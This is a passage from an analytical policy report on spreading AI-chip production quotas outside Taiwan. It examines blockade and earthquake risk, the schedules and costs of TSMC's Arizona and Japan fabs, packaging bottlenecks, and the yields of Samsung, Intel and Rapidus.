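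A blockade or invasion would do much more damage in an uncapped market than under a flat cap. If output doubled every year, each year's production would be about as large as everything made before it, so losing one year would roughly halve the world's expected stock of chips. A flat cap removes that growth, so a lost year would take away a smaller share of the stock.

Supporters of a cap might not mind losing Taiwan's output, because a blockade would have much the same effect as the ban on new AI chips that Scher and colleagues keep as a fallback. But American companies would lose most of their supply, while China's own chipmakers would account for some of the remaining output. An agreement meant to reassure both governments might not survive that imbalance for long.

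A war over Taiwan would also hurt companies that buy chips for phones, computers and cars. Bloomberg's analysts think that Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales, and that worldwide smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80%. Revenue from personal computers would fall less, by 30–40%, because Intel makes many of its own processors. Taiwan supplies about 18% of the chips that carmakers need, which puts up to 1.9 million BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen vehicles at risk in 2026. Many chips for electric cars are easier to replace because they use nodes of 28 nm or older.

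A quota for AI chips would also protect these industries, but only slightly. Accelerators took only about 12% of wafers at 3 to 5 nm in 2025, so moving 30% of accelerator production abroad would have moved less than 4% of all wafers at those nodes. In an emergency the new fabs could switch to phone processors, but they would cover only a small part of the shortage. The trillions of dollars in the Bloomberg estimate should therefore not be counted as a benefit of diversifying AI quota, because most of that money depends on where companies make everything other than AI chips.

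### Who would hold the quota after an invasion?

If Taiwan's quota belonged to the territory, China could claim it by taking the island. Under the freeze in the illustration, China would hold 90% of the world's right to make AI chips, in addition to its own share. The claim might be worth little at first, because the fabs would probably be damaged or short of parts. But other countries would be limited to their 10 units unless the parties changed the quotas, and China could use its veto over equipment transfers to block replacement fabs.

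The agreement could suspend a territory's quota when another state blockades or occupies it, and automatically pass the unused amount to other members. China might refuse to sign such a clause, since it would call a blockade of Taiwan an internal matter. Assigning quotas to companies instead of territories would avoid part of the problem, because TSMC could use its quota in Arizona or Japan. But extra quota would help in a crisis only if there were already fabs and packaging plants where it could be used.

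Peaceful unification would leave Taiwan's fabs undamaged and running, but Nvidia and its customers might no longer be able to use them. Bloomberg suggests that Washington might then extend its export controls on China to the island.

### Which places are far enough away?

Japan would be a good place for extra capacity during a quarantine, or during a blockade that stayed close to Taiwan. Its fabs could keep working, and CSIS recommends using Japanese ports to transfer cargo to ships that would run the blockade. Japan would be much less safe in a wider war, because China might attack the US bases there to keep American forces out of the fight. In five of the 26 war games, players could choose freely whether to escalate. Two of those five ended with Chinese missiles hitting Japan and Guam and American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland.

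South Korea is also at risk. Bloomberg's war scenario reduces South Korea's GDP by 23% and Japan's by 14.7%, assuming that ports in both countries lose capacity. These losses don't imply that any fab is hit. But SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron could not supply the world's high-bandwidth memory without them.

Arizona and Texas are much farther from the fighting, and Bloomberg assumes that neither China nor the United States strikes the other's homeland. A full war could include such strikes, but a fab in Phoenix would still be safer than one in Japan. Europe is farther away too, although TSMC designed its fab in Dresden for nodes too old for current accelerators. Distance protects only the production steps that have moved out of Taiwan. In October 2025, when Nvidia's chief executive celebrated the first AI chip made in Arizona, the processor still had to go to Taiwan for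 packaging.

A sensible allocation might therefore place some processor production in Japan and enough fabrication, packaging and memory production in the United States to finish accelerators there. This would cost more than choosing one host country, and the American share would revive Beijing's worry about withdrawal.

### Earthquakes

Earthquakes also threaten Taiwan's fabs. In January 2025 a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck southern Taiwan, where TSMC makes many of its most advanced chips. TSMC had to scrap some wafers and estimated its losses after insurance at about NT$5.3 billion (roughly US$160 million). It did not say how many wafers it scrapped, but press estimates were in the tens of thousands. Even if it lost 30,000 wafers, all at 3 to 5 nm, that would have been only about 1% of a year's output at those nodes.

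A stronger earthquake could do far more damage, but TSMC has fabs in the north, centre and south of Taiwan, and one earthquake is unlikely to disable them all. Spreading production within the island therefore gives some protection against earthquakes, but none against a blockade. Japan is at least as prone to earthquakes, and a destructive one hit Kumamoto, where TSMC now has its Japanese fab, in 2016. But the same earthquake would not hit both Taiwan and Kumamoto, so moving production to Japan diversifies this risk about as well as moving it to Arizona.

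## TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Japan

A quota for factories outside Taiwan would go largely to TSMC, at least at first, because no other foundry makes accelerators at a similar scale. TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Japan are therefore the best evidence of how long moving production abroad takes and how much it costs. TSMC already makes 4 nm chips in volume in Phoenix, and the extra cost per accelerator appears to be small, but the processors still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

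### From announcement to first chips

TSMC announced a $12 billion fab in Phoenix in 2020, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). The company planned to make 20,000 wafers a month there from 2024. In July 2023 Mark Liu, then chairman, postponed production to 2025 because Arizona had too few skilled workers to install the machines. TSMC wanted to fly in technicians from Taiwan, but local building unions objected. In January 2024 the company also delayed its second fab from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. C.C. Wei, who succeeded Liu, said in early 2025 that every step needed a permit and that approval took at least twice as long as in Taiwan.

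The first Arizona fab began commercial production in the fourth quarter of 2024, Focus Taiwan reports. That was about three and a half years after construction started, which is slower than TSMC originally planned but within the three to five years that Wei now gives for any new fab.

Yields in Arizona seem to be good. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, who ran TSMC's American business, put them about four percentage points above those of similar fabs in Taiwan, and TSMC has since called them comparable. Both claims come from the company, but its customers' orders give some independent support, because a fab with poor yields would struggle to fill them. At a ceremony in Phoenix in December 2026, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that AMD had shipped millions of server processors made in Arizona, and Apple's Tim Cook expected the site to make over 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, according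 to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026). But accelerator processors are much larger than phone chips, and a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect.

Apple's order also suggests roughly how many accelerator wafers the site could make in an emergency. If a wafer holds about 500 good phone-sized chips, which is a guess, making 100 million chips a year takes 200,000 wafers. That is about half the number of wafers the four largest AI chip designers used worldwide in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures.

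TSMC's Arizona subsidiary lost about NT$14 billion in 2024. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen 2026) reports that the first fab was contributing to profits by July 2026. In December 2025, TrendForce cited investors who expected high costs to hurt the American business until the second fab reached mass production. Each later fab will probably go through a similar period, in which TSMC pays for machines and staff before the fab has many chips to sell.

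### The later fabs

TSMC's pledge for Arizona grew from $12 billion to $65 billion for three fabs, then to $165 billion in March 2025. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, Wei added another $100 billion, for a total of $265 billion. The new money is for fabs at 2 nm and below and for advanced packaging. Wei attributed the increase to demand from American customers, though the Trump administration had also been pressing Taiwan to move chipmaking, partly through tariffs. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) lists ten wafer fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre. The US government has awarded up to $6.6 billion in grants for the three-fab plan, about a tenth of its cost, and up to $5 billion in loans.

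TSMC intends to spend the $265 billion but has set no dates for doing so. When two analysts asked Wei about the schedule in July, he told both that it would depend on the market. When Trump broke ground on the fifth fab in December 2026, he put the total at $365 billion, and TSMC clarified that it was still $265 billion, as People News' *台積電赴美新局》川普喊3650億美元、首批1.4奈米美製 台積電揭真實布局* reports. Trump also said that the fab would make the world's first 1.4 nm chips. TSMC included its 1.4 nm process, A14, in its plans for the whole site but gave no date for using it there.

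On the October 2026 call, Wei said that TSMC had finished building the second Arizona fab and was installing machines, with mass production due in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of plan (NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026)). The third fab's start date is less certain. 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, expects it to contribute from 2028 at the earliest, while TSMC has promised volume production only by the end of the decade. Focus Taiwan reported in January that machines would start arriving in 2026, but Chen later reported that they would arrive in September 2027. The second fab needs about a year from its first machines to mass production. If the third takes as long, it would start in the second half of 2028, so 周's date looks achievable but leaves no room for delays.

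| Fab | Process | Progress by late 2026 | Volume production | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona 1 | 4 nm | in production | since late 2024 | Focus Taiwan |
| Arizona 2 | 3 nm | installing machines | third quarter of 2027 | NOWnews |
| Arizona 3 | 2 nm and 1.6 nm | under construction | 2028 at the earliest | 周 |
| Arizona 4 | 2 nm or newer | site preparation | no date | Chen |
| Arizona 5 | 2 nm or newer | construction just starting | no date | The Korea Times |
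| Kumamoto 2 | 3 nm | under construction | 2028 | NOWnews |

TSMC may also build in Texas. It has told officials there that a property tax cut would help decide whether it builds a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County. It is also discussing a role in Terafab, the chip complex that Elon Musk plans with Tesla and SpaceX. Wei insists that TSMC must operate any fab it takes part in, whereas Musk wants Terafab to run its own fabs, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Musk is aiming for volume production in the second half of 2028 but admits the date is very uncertain.

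TSMC is expanding faster in Taiwan than abroad. In July Wei said it was building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan, and in October he said five or six were under way abroad. Taiwan also seems to get new capacity sooner. TSMC expects a new 3 nm fab in Tainan to start production in the first half of 2027 and has decided to add another for the first half of 2028, less than two years after the October call. That would be very fast for a fab built from scratch, so TSMC may already have had part of the site ready.

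### Arizona's share of 2 nm capacity

In April 2025 TSMC said that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and more advanced nodes would be in Arizona once it had completed its plans there. For now, the share is about zero, because TSMC makes its 2 nm chips in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, and Arizona can't make any until its third fab opens.

TSMC doesn't appear to have updated the 30% figure. In January 2026 its managers said only that a significant proportion of 2 nm capacity would be in the United States and that Taiwan would remain the main base, according to a summary in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Its Arizona plan has grown a lot since 2025, so the share could now end up higher. The 2025 plan had six Arizona fabs, of which four would probably have used 2 nm or newer. If all fabs were the same size, a 30% share would have implied about nine such fabs in Taiwan. Adding four in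 Arizona and none in Taiwan would raise the share to about 46%. To keep it at 30%, TSMC would have to add about nine in Taiwan, where it is building 13 plants, some of them for packaging. Fabs differ in size, so this estimate only shows that the share now depends at least as much on what TSMC builds in Taiwan as on what it builds in Arizona.

Taiwan's economics ministry forecasts 15% for the United States in 2030, while TSMC's figure is 30%. The two are compatible because the ministry also counts 3 nm, where Taiwan has a long head start, and because TSMC gave no year for its figure. The ministry's figure is probably the better guide for a quota that starts before 2030. Arizona's 4 nm and 3 nm fabs also matter more for such a quota than its 2 nm fabs, because today's accelerators use 4 nm and 3 nm processes.

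### The 3 nm fab in Japan

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto has been in volume production since late 2024, but it makes image sensors and other chips at older nodes. The second fab could make accelerators. When TSMC began building it in 2025, Wei said its schedule would depend on customer demand and market conditions, as TrendForce reported that October. By April 2026, the company had decided to make 3 nm chips there, starting in 2028. According to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026), TSMC doesn't normally add capacity to a node once it has reached its target, but demand for AI chips was so strong that the company planned three more 3 nm fabs, one each in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan.

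A production cap would remove much of that demand. If the world could make only a fixed number of accelerators, TSMC's fabs in Taiwan might be able to supply most of them. The company would then have less reason to finish the Kumamoto fab on time, or the later Arizona fabs, whose schedule Wei also ties to the market. The foreign fabs might therefore need their own quotas to get built.

### Why the cost estimates disagree

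Estimates of the extra cost of making chips in America range from under 10% to several hundred per cent, mostly because they measure different things.

The highest figure is for construction. Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, said in January 2023 that buildings and facilities could cost four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. But most of the cost of a leading-edge fab is machines, which cost about the same everywhere. If a fab in Taiwan needs $4 billion of buildings and $16 billion of machines, and buildings cost 4.5 times as much in Arizona, the same fab costs $34 billion there, or 70% more. Spreading the cost of the buildings over 20 years and the machines over five gives a yearly charge of $3.4 billion in Taiwan and $4.1 billion in Arizona, about 21% more. If these charges make up half the cost of a wafer, the wafer costs about 10% more in Arizona.

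That is close to the lowest estimate. In 2025 TechInsights put the cost of processing a wafer in Arizona at less than 10% above Taiwan's. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said in 2022 that American chips cost about 50% more, but he based that figure on the company's experience with a much older and smaller plant in the Pacific Northwest.

Su said in July 2025 that AMD paid more than 5% but less than 20% extra for chips from Arizona. This premium needn't match the percentage increase in TSMC's costs, because TSMC's prices are far above its costs. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. At that margin, a wafer that sells for $18,000 would cost about $6,000 to make. If that cost rose by 20%, TSMC could recover the increase by charging 7% more. If it charged 20% more, it would earn the same profit per wafer even with costs almost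 60% higher. Because demand is well above supply, TSMC could probably raise prices by more than its extra costs.

TSMC expects its new foreign fabs to lower its company-wide gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points in the early years and by 3 to 4 points later. The effect so far has been smaller, at 1 to 2 points in 2025, according to a call summary by VectorShift, and nearly 2 points in 2026. TSMC's revenue for 2026 should be about $176 billion, so the lost gross profit is about $3.5 billion. Huang expected a larger effect from starting up the 2 nm process, mostly in Taiwan, which he said would lower the margin by 3 to 4 points in the second half of the year.

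A 2-point drop in TSMC's overall margin can still mean high costs in its foreign fabs. Suppose these fabs bring in 10% of revenue and charge the same prices as those in Taiwan, where the margin is 68%. A margin of 48% in the foreign fabs would pull the average down to 66%. Their costs would then be about 60% above Taiwan's, a gap many times the one TechInsights estimated for a wafer. Part of the gap is probably temporary, because a new fab records depreciation on all its machines before it reaches full capacity. The foreign fabs also make cheaper, older chips, which may have lower margins wherever TSMC makes them. If the foreign fabs brought in 30% of revenue and lowered the overall margin by 3.5 points, their costs would be only about 37% above Taiwan's. TSMC's margin could therefore fall further even as its foreign fabs became more efficient.

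### What the premium adds to an accelerator

Neither TSMC nor Nvidia publishes its prices, so these numbers are assumptions. If a wafer costs $18,000 and yields 30 good processors, the wafer cost is $600 per processor. If the same wafer costs 20% more in Arizona, each processor costs $120 more, which is 0.4% of the price of an accelerator that sells for about $30,000.

| Illustration: extra cost per accelerator | 30 good chips per wafer | 15 good chips per wafer |
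|---|---|---|
| Wafer costs 5% more | $30 (0.1%) | $60 (0.2%) |
| Wafer costs 20% more | $120 (0.4%) | $240 (0.8%) |
| Wafer costs 50% more | $300 (1%) | $600 (2%) |
| Wafer costs 100% more | $600 (2%) | $1,200 (4%) |

The second column also applies to an accelerator that needs two processors, like Nvidia's Blackwell. The premium is still small for such an accelerator because the silicon makes up so little of its price. The cost would rise further if yields were much worse in Arizona than in Taiwan.

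The total extra cost would also be modest. Moving 30% of the processors that the four largest designers used in 2025 would have involved about 120,000 wafers, which at an extra $3,600 each comes to about $430 million a year. Companies that sell accelerators for tens of thousands of dollars could pay this without much difficulty, and under a cap they could easily pass it on because customers would have nowhere else to buy.

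### Capital, time and engineers

The $120 leaves out some of the biggest costs. In the construction example, the Arizona fab needs $14 billion more upfront, and investors expect a return on that money. At 8%, that return is $1.1 billion a year. If the fab makes 30,000 wafers a month, this adds about $3,100 a wafer, or roughly another $100 for each accelerator. A 20% price premium might cover part of this. Even if it covered none, the total extra cost would still be under 1% of the accelerator's price.

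Raising the money is harder than paying the premium. The $265 billion for Arizona is more than four times TSMC's entire capital budget for 2026, which is $60–64 billion. The company can afford this because it expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030. Under a flat cap, its AI chip business would stop growing, but it would still have to finance new fabs abroad, and some of its machines in Taiwan would stand idle. It could convert those machines to other products, or perhaps ship them to Arizona, though under MIRI's draft treaty the Executive Council would have to approve the shipment.

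Construction delays would also have different effects under a cap. In today's shortage, a late fab means fewer chips for TSMC's customers. If a cap had already fixed total production, fabs in Taiwan could make the missing chips until the new fab was ready, if the rules let the quota stay there until then. The delay would not reduce the supply of accelerators, but it would leave the world exposed to a blockade for longer.

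A shortage of engineers may limit TSMC's expansion abroad more than anything else. TSMC has more than 3,500 employees in Arizona, and its expansion plan would support over 18,000 people working on the site, according to 聯合新聞網's *影／台積電美國亞利桑納州新廠目前規模有多大？*. It has to find or train them while it staffs 13 new plants in Taiwan and others in Japan and Germany. Experienced engineers from Taiwan can help start a fab in Phoenix, but the fabs in Taiwan lose them when they go. A shortage of workers delayed the first Arizona fab, and money alone could not fix that quickly. A quota designed to move production to several new countries at once would probably run into the same problem.

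### The packaging gap

If Taiwan were blockaded now, the Phoenix fab could keep making processors, but TSMC would have almost nowhere outside Taiwan to package them. Processors already on the island would be stuck there. If the Phoenix fab made 10,000 accelerator wafers a month and its processors spent about eight weeks in Taiwan, up to half a million of those processors could be there at any time.

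TSMC is short of packaging capacity everywhere. Wei said in July that the shortage was limiting his customers' growth, and in October that TSMC still couldn't meet demand for CoWoS despite large expansions every year. Much of the new capacity is in Taiwan. TSMC is turning Taibao, in Chiayi county, into one of the world's largest packaging bases, according to Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (2026). Unless the Arizona plants grow as well, this expansion will make accelerators more dependent on Taiwan even as wafer production spreads to other countries.

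The cost of building packaging plants is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Packaging, testing, mask-making and a few other items take only 10–20% of TSMC's 2026 capital budget, compared with 70–80% for advanced wafer processes. Experience probably matters more. TSMC packages its largest current CoWoS products with a yield above 98%, according to 周. When packaging fails, the manufacturer can lose a good processor and several stacks of expensive memory. If those parts cost $3,000 per accelerator, the parts for each working accelerator would cost about $3,060 at a 98% yield and about $3,330 at 90%. A new plant with a 90% yield would add more than twice as much to the cost of an accelerator as the 20% wafer premium.

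Large-scale chip packaging in Arizona will probably begin in 2028. Amkor, an American company, agreed in 2024 to work with TSMC on advanced packaging in the state. In October 2025 it started building a plant in Peoria, near Phoenix, and planned to begin production there in early 2028. In January 2026 TSMC was applying for a permit for its own first packaging plant in Arizona. It now plans two there but gave no opening date on its July call. If they take as long to build as a fab, they would open between 2029 and 2031, though packaging plants are simpler and might be ready sooner.

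Until then, TSMC might let another company package its wafers. Wei said in July that he would welcome Intel's competing packaging technology, because it would let customers use more of TSMC's wafers.

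## Samsung, Intel and Rapidus as alternative producers

TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Japan move production out of Taiwan, but they leave almost all of it with one company. Quota could also go to three rivals that make, or plan to make, leading-edge processors elsewhere: Samsung of South Korea, Intel of the United States, and Rapidus, a Japanese start-up with heavy state backing. None yet makes accelerators in volume on its newest process. Samsung and Intel could plausibly start in 2027 or 2028, but Rapidus probably won't until 2029 or later.

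| Position in December 2026 | Samsung | Intel | Rapidus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 2 nm | 18A (roughly 1.8 nm), then 14A | 2 nm |
| Site | Taylor, Texas | Arizona and Oregon, later Ohio | Chitose, Hokkaido |
| Reported yield | 50–80% | 70% for 18A | none |
| Outside customers | Tesla; Broadcom possible | one, unnamed, for 18A-P | no volume customer as of July |
| Volume production | 2027 | 18A now, for Intel's own chips; 14A for others in 2029 | simpler chips by March 2028, AI chips a year or more later |

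### Yield and chip size

A yield figure means little without the size of the chip, because larger chips catch more of the defects that particles and printing faults leave on a wafer. If defects fall at random, a chip of area A on a wafer with D defects per unit of area has A × D defects on average. If a single defect ruins a chip, the yield is the chance of having none:

yield = e^(−A × D)

A phone processor measures about 1 cm². An accelerator's processor can measure about 8 cm², close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. About 64 processors of that size fit on a wafer.

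| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip | Good 8 cm² chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 29 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 13 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 9% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% | 1 |

A fab with 0.3 defects per cm² therefore has a respectable yield on phone chips, but it produces only a fifth as many accelerator processors per wafer as a fab with 0.1. Mature processes usually have 0.1 to 0.2 defects per cm², according to TechSpot's *Intel's troubled 18A chip process is finally running smoothly*.

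The formula exaggerates the gap between the two fabs. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched. An accelerator also contains many identical computing units, so its designer can switch off a faulty one and sell the chip with slightly less computing power. Suppose this saved every chip that had exactly one defect. The fab with 0.1 defects per cm² would then get 52 saleable chips from a wafer and the fab with 0.3 would get 20, a ratio of 2.6 to 1 instead of 5 to 1.

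### Samsung in Texas

Samsung announced the Taylor fab in November 2021 and promised production by the second half of 2024. Tech Times' *Samsung Taylor Fab Production Confirmed for 2027* (2026) attributes part of the delay to Samsung's decision to switch the site from the planned 4 nm process to 2 nm. Construction also stalled for much of 2024 because Samsung had no committed customers and was struggling with yields, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*.

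In July 2025, Tesla gave Samsung a reason to finish the plant by signing a $16.5 billion contract that runs through 2033. Samsung shares production of Tesla's AI5 chip with TSMC and will make its successor, AI6, alone. Samsung installed the first machines in April 2026 and aims to produce about 50,000 wafers a month. That would be more than accelerators from the four largest designers used worldwide in 2025, though Tesla will take much of the output.

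Reports disagree about when trial runs at Taylor would start. In September, CNews' *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (2026) expected them within weeks. In November, Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* cited a Korea Herald report that they would start in mid-to-late December. Samsung has promised only that the fab will be operational by the end of 2026 and increase production in 2027. AI6 is due in the second half of 2027, about six months later than planned. Samsung plans a second fab at Taylor for 2030.

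The yield figures are harder to trust because they all come from unnamed sources or outside analysts. Analysts estimated a yield of about 50% when Samsung started making its own Exynos 2600 phone processor at 2 nm in September 2025. Asianet Newsable's *Samsung's $37B Texas chip plant installs machines for Tesla production* reports industry estimates of 50–60% by April 2026, against 80–90% for TSMC. CNews cites a Bloomberg figure of about 60% and newer reports in the technology press of about 80%. The Samsung figures presumably describe its lines in South Korea, since Taylor had not started production.

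If these figures are for phone chips of about 1 cm², the formula implies much lower yields for accelerators. A 60% yield on such a phone chip would mean a yield under 2% on an 8 cm² accelerator, or about 1 good chip per wafer. An 80% yield would mean about 17%, or 11 good chips per wafer. Selling chips with one defect would raise the number of usable chips per wafer to about 5 and 30, respectively. The conversion is rough, because some losses on a new process come from design problems that don't grow with chip area. Still, whether Samsung's yield is 60% or 80% matters much more for accelerators than for phones.

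Taylor's customers would only partly count as AI chip customers under a cap. Tesla wants AI5 first for its humanoid robot and its data centres, and AI6 for cars, robots and data centres. An agreement that covered only data-centre chips would have to count some AI5 and AI6 chips and ignore others of the same design.

Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips, could bring larger orders. In July 2026 it signed a memorandum with Samsung for memory and foundry work that could exceed $200 billion over five years, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung* (2026). But the memorandum is not an order, and in October *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) still described Broadcom's 2 nm orders as potential and dependent on how Samsung's Taylor plant performs. *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026)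 reports that Amazon and Google are also considering Samsung. However, those chips are general-purpose server processors, and Samsung would probably not get full orders until 2028, according to *Samsung может получить контракты на производство 2-нанометровых процессоров Amazon Graviton 6* (2026).

Samsung has an advantage over Intel and Rapidus because it also makes high-bandwidth memory. It could in principle supply both main parts of an accelerator, although the memory would come from South Korea.

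### Intel's 18A and 14A

Intel already makes 18A chips in volume in the United States. In a July 2026 note reported by TechSpot, the investment research firm BlueFin Research Partners put output at about 30,000 wafers a month from Arizona and Oregon. Intel needs that capacity for its own processors. It offers outside customers a variant called 18A-P, which has reached risk production, the stage when a fab makes early wafers before fully proving the process. On 18 November, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer without naming it. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the customer chose 18A-P. It is not public whether the customer will have Intel make an AI chip.

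Shilov (2026) reports in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* that Tan put the yield of 18A at 70%. BlueFin thought 18A had about 0.1 defects per cm². These figures are consistent only if Tan meant a chip of about 3.6 cm², but Intel's first 18A product, the Panther Lake laptop processor, uses much smaller pieces of silicon. If he meant a 1 cm² chip, a 70% yield implies 0.36 defects per cm². An 8 cm² processor would then have a yield of about 6%, compared with 45% at BlueFin's defect density.

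Part of the discrepancy could come from the definition of yield. Some chips work but miss their speed or power targets, and a company can count these as failures or as successes. In March 2026 Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said that some wafers yielded far more good chips than others. Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* (2026) calls this variation typical of a young process and reports that Intel did not expect normal industry yields until 2027. Intel's forecast gives some reason to doubt BlueFin's more optimistic figure.

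Intel's next process, 14A, will come too late for a quota that starts before 2029. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* gives 2028 for volume production of Intel's own chips, and BlueFin gives 2029 for outside customers. Zinsner said in August that defects on 14A were falling faster than on any Intel process since 22 nm. International Business Times Australia's *Intel Says 14A Chip Defect Reduction Is Its Best Progress* (2026) explains that he was comparing the speed of improvement about two years before production and did not give the number of defects.

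Intel's packaging may become useful before its processors do. Its EMIB technology joins chips through small silicon bridges set into the base, whereas CoWoS uses a full interposer. In November, Microsoft became the first company to publicly agree to use EMIB. If Intel builds enough EMIB capacity in the United States, processors from TSMC's Arizona fabs would no longer have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

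A quota for Intel would also have a political drawback. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that the US government owns 10% of the company, which it received in exchange for $8.9 billion in promised subsidies, and that Nvidia has agreed to invest another $5 billion. Beijing might accept a TSMC fab in Arizona more easily than a fab partly owned by the US government, its main rival in the agreement.

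### Rapidus in Hokkaido

Rapidus began in 2022 and has never sold a chip. The Japanese government has committed about $15 billion, IBM supplies the underlying technology, and the company showed working 2 nm transistors on its pilot line in July 2025. The next step was to combine them into SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. Foundries use SRAM to test a new process because it packs transistors so densely. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, relays a Bloomberg report that Rapidus missed its summer 2026 target for working memory cells. Schilling, in *Probleme bei der SRAM-Fertigung*, adds that the project was months behind and had trouble with particles in the cleanroom.

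Rapidus's chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, said in October that preparations were on schedule. On 3 December the company postponed production of some cutting-edge chips to the year ending March 2029 or later, but kept others on schedule for the year ending March 2028. A spokesperson attributed the delay to potential customers' rising demands, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. That explanation and the reports of technical trouble could both be true.

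The delay affects the chips that an AI quota would cover. 聯合新聞網's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年*, citing the Japanese business daily Nikkei, says that Rapidus will first make a standard version for cars and robots. It could give customers the design rules for that version in early 2027, but those for high-performance AI chips only around 2028. Alto Adige's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026) reports that the standard chips will come in small volumes and that Nikkei expects the large orders to be for AI.

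Rapidus also lacks customers. *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan's government and private investors* (Tom's Hardware) reports that in February the company was talking to more than 60 companies and planned to start at 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within a year. By July, none had committed to a large order (James 2026, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*). A guaranteed quota might matter most to Rapidus, but the parties would reserve part of the world's supply for a fab that may not work.

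### Quotas in wafers and quotas in chips

Suppose negotiators want 290,000 processors a year, which requires 10,000 wafers at 29 good chips per wafer. They give 30% of the quota to a newcomer that gets 6 good chips from each wafer.

| Illustration | TSMC's wafers | Newcomer's wafers | Working chips | Newcomer's share of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC makes everything | 10,000 | 0 | 290,000 | 0% |
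| 30% moved, quota in wafers | 7,000 | 3,000 | 221,000 | 8% |
| 30% moved, quota in working chips | 7,000 | 14,500 | 290,000 | 30% |

If the quota counts wafers, world output falls 24% below the intended level. Production is also much less diversified than the quota, because the newcomer holds 30% of the quota but makes only 8% of the chips. If TSMC's share were all made in Taiwan and a blockade stopped production there, the world would have 18,000 new processors a year instead of the intended 87,000. Giving the same quota to TSMC's Arizona fab would avoid most of this loss, since its yields are close to those in Taiwan.

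If the quota counts working chips, output doesn't fall, but the newcomer needs almost five times as many wafers as TSMC. The extra cost is tolerable. At $18,000 a wafer, the silicon in each of the newcomer's processors costs about $3,000 instead of about $620, which adds 8% to the price of a $30,000 accelerator. Capacity would be a bigger obstacle. Moving 30% of accelerator production in 2025 would have taken about 10,000 wafers a month at TSMC's yields and about 48,000 at the newcomer's, which is nearly all of the capacity planned for Taylor. Selling partly defective chips would cut the newcomer's requirement to about 26,000. A 2 nm processor can also do more computing than a 4 nm one of the same size, so a fab at the newer node would need to make fewer processors.

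Wafers are easier to count than working chips, because inspectors can watch them enter the fab. Under a quota in working chips, the maker has a reason to report good chips as rejects and sell them secretly, so inspectors would need to see the rejects destroyed or count finished accelerators at the packaging plant. At a newcomer with a 9% yield, they would have to account for about ten rejects for every good chip. The agreement would also need a rule for chips with some units switched off. Counting each as a whole chip would encourage makers to throw the weaker ones away, whereas a quota in total computing power would let them use those too.

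The choice of unit also changes how much a newcomer gains by raising its yield. A higher yield gives it more accelerators to sell at scarcity prices if the quota is set in wafers, but only lowers its wafer costs if the quota is set in chips. Wafer quotas therefore reward improvement more strongly, but the world has fewer accelerators until yields rise.

### Learning by volume

Yields rise mainly because engineers find out why chips fail. They test the finished chips, trace failures to a particular machine, material or pattern, correct the fault, and run more wafers to check the fix. Engineers at a busy fab have more failures to study and can try more corrections. Intel said in late 2025 that yields on 18A were improving by about 7% a month. According to Jacobs in *Japan wants back into the chip race*, most fabs handle wafers in batches for some steps, but Rapidus hopes to learn more from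 each wafer by processing them one at a time, so that its engineers can adjust the machines as they go.

Suppose the number of defects per cm² falls by 20% each time a fab's total output doubles. Getting from 0.3 to 0.1 then takes about five doublings, so a fab that reached 0.3 after its first 10,000 wafers would reach 0.1 after about 320,000. That would take about a year at 25,000 wafers a month, but more than ten years at 2,500. The real rate could be quite different, but a small quota on its own would clearly reduce a fab's defects only slowly.

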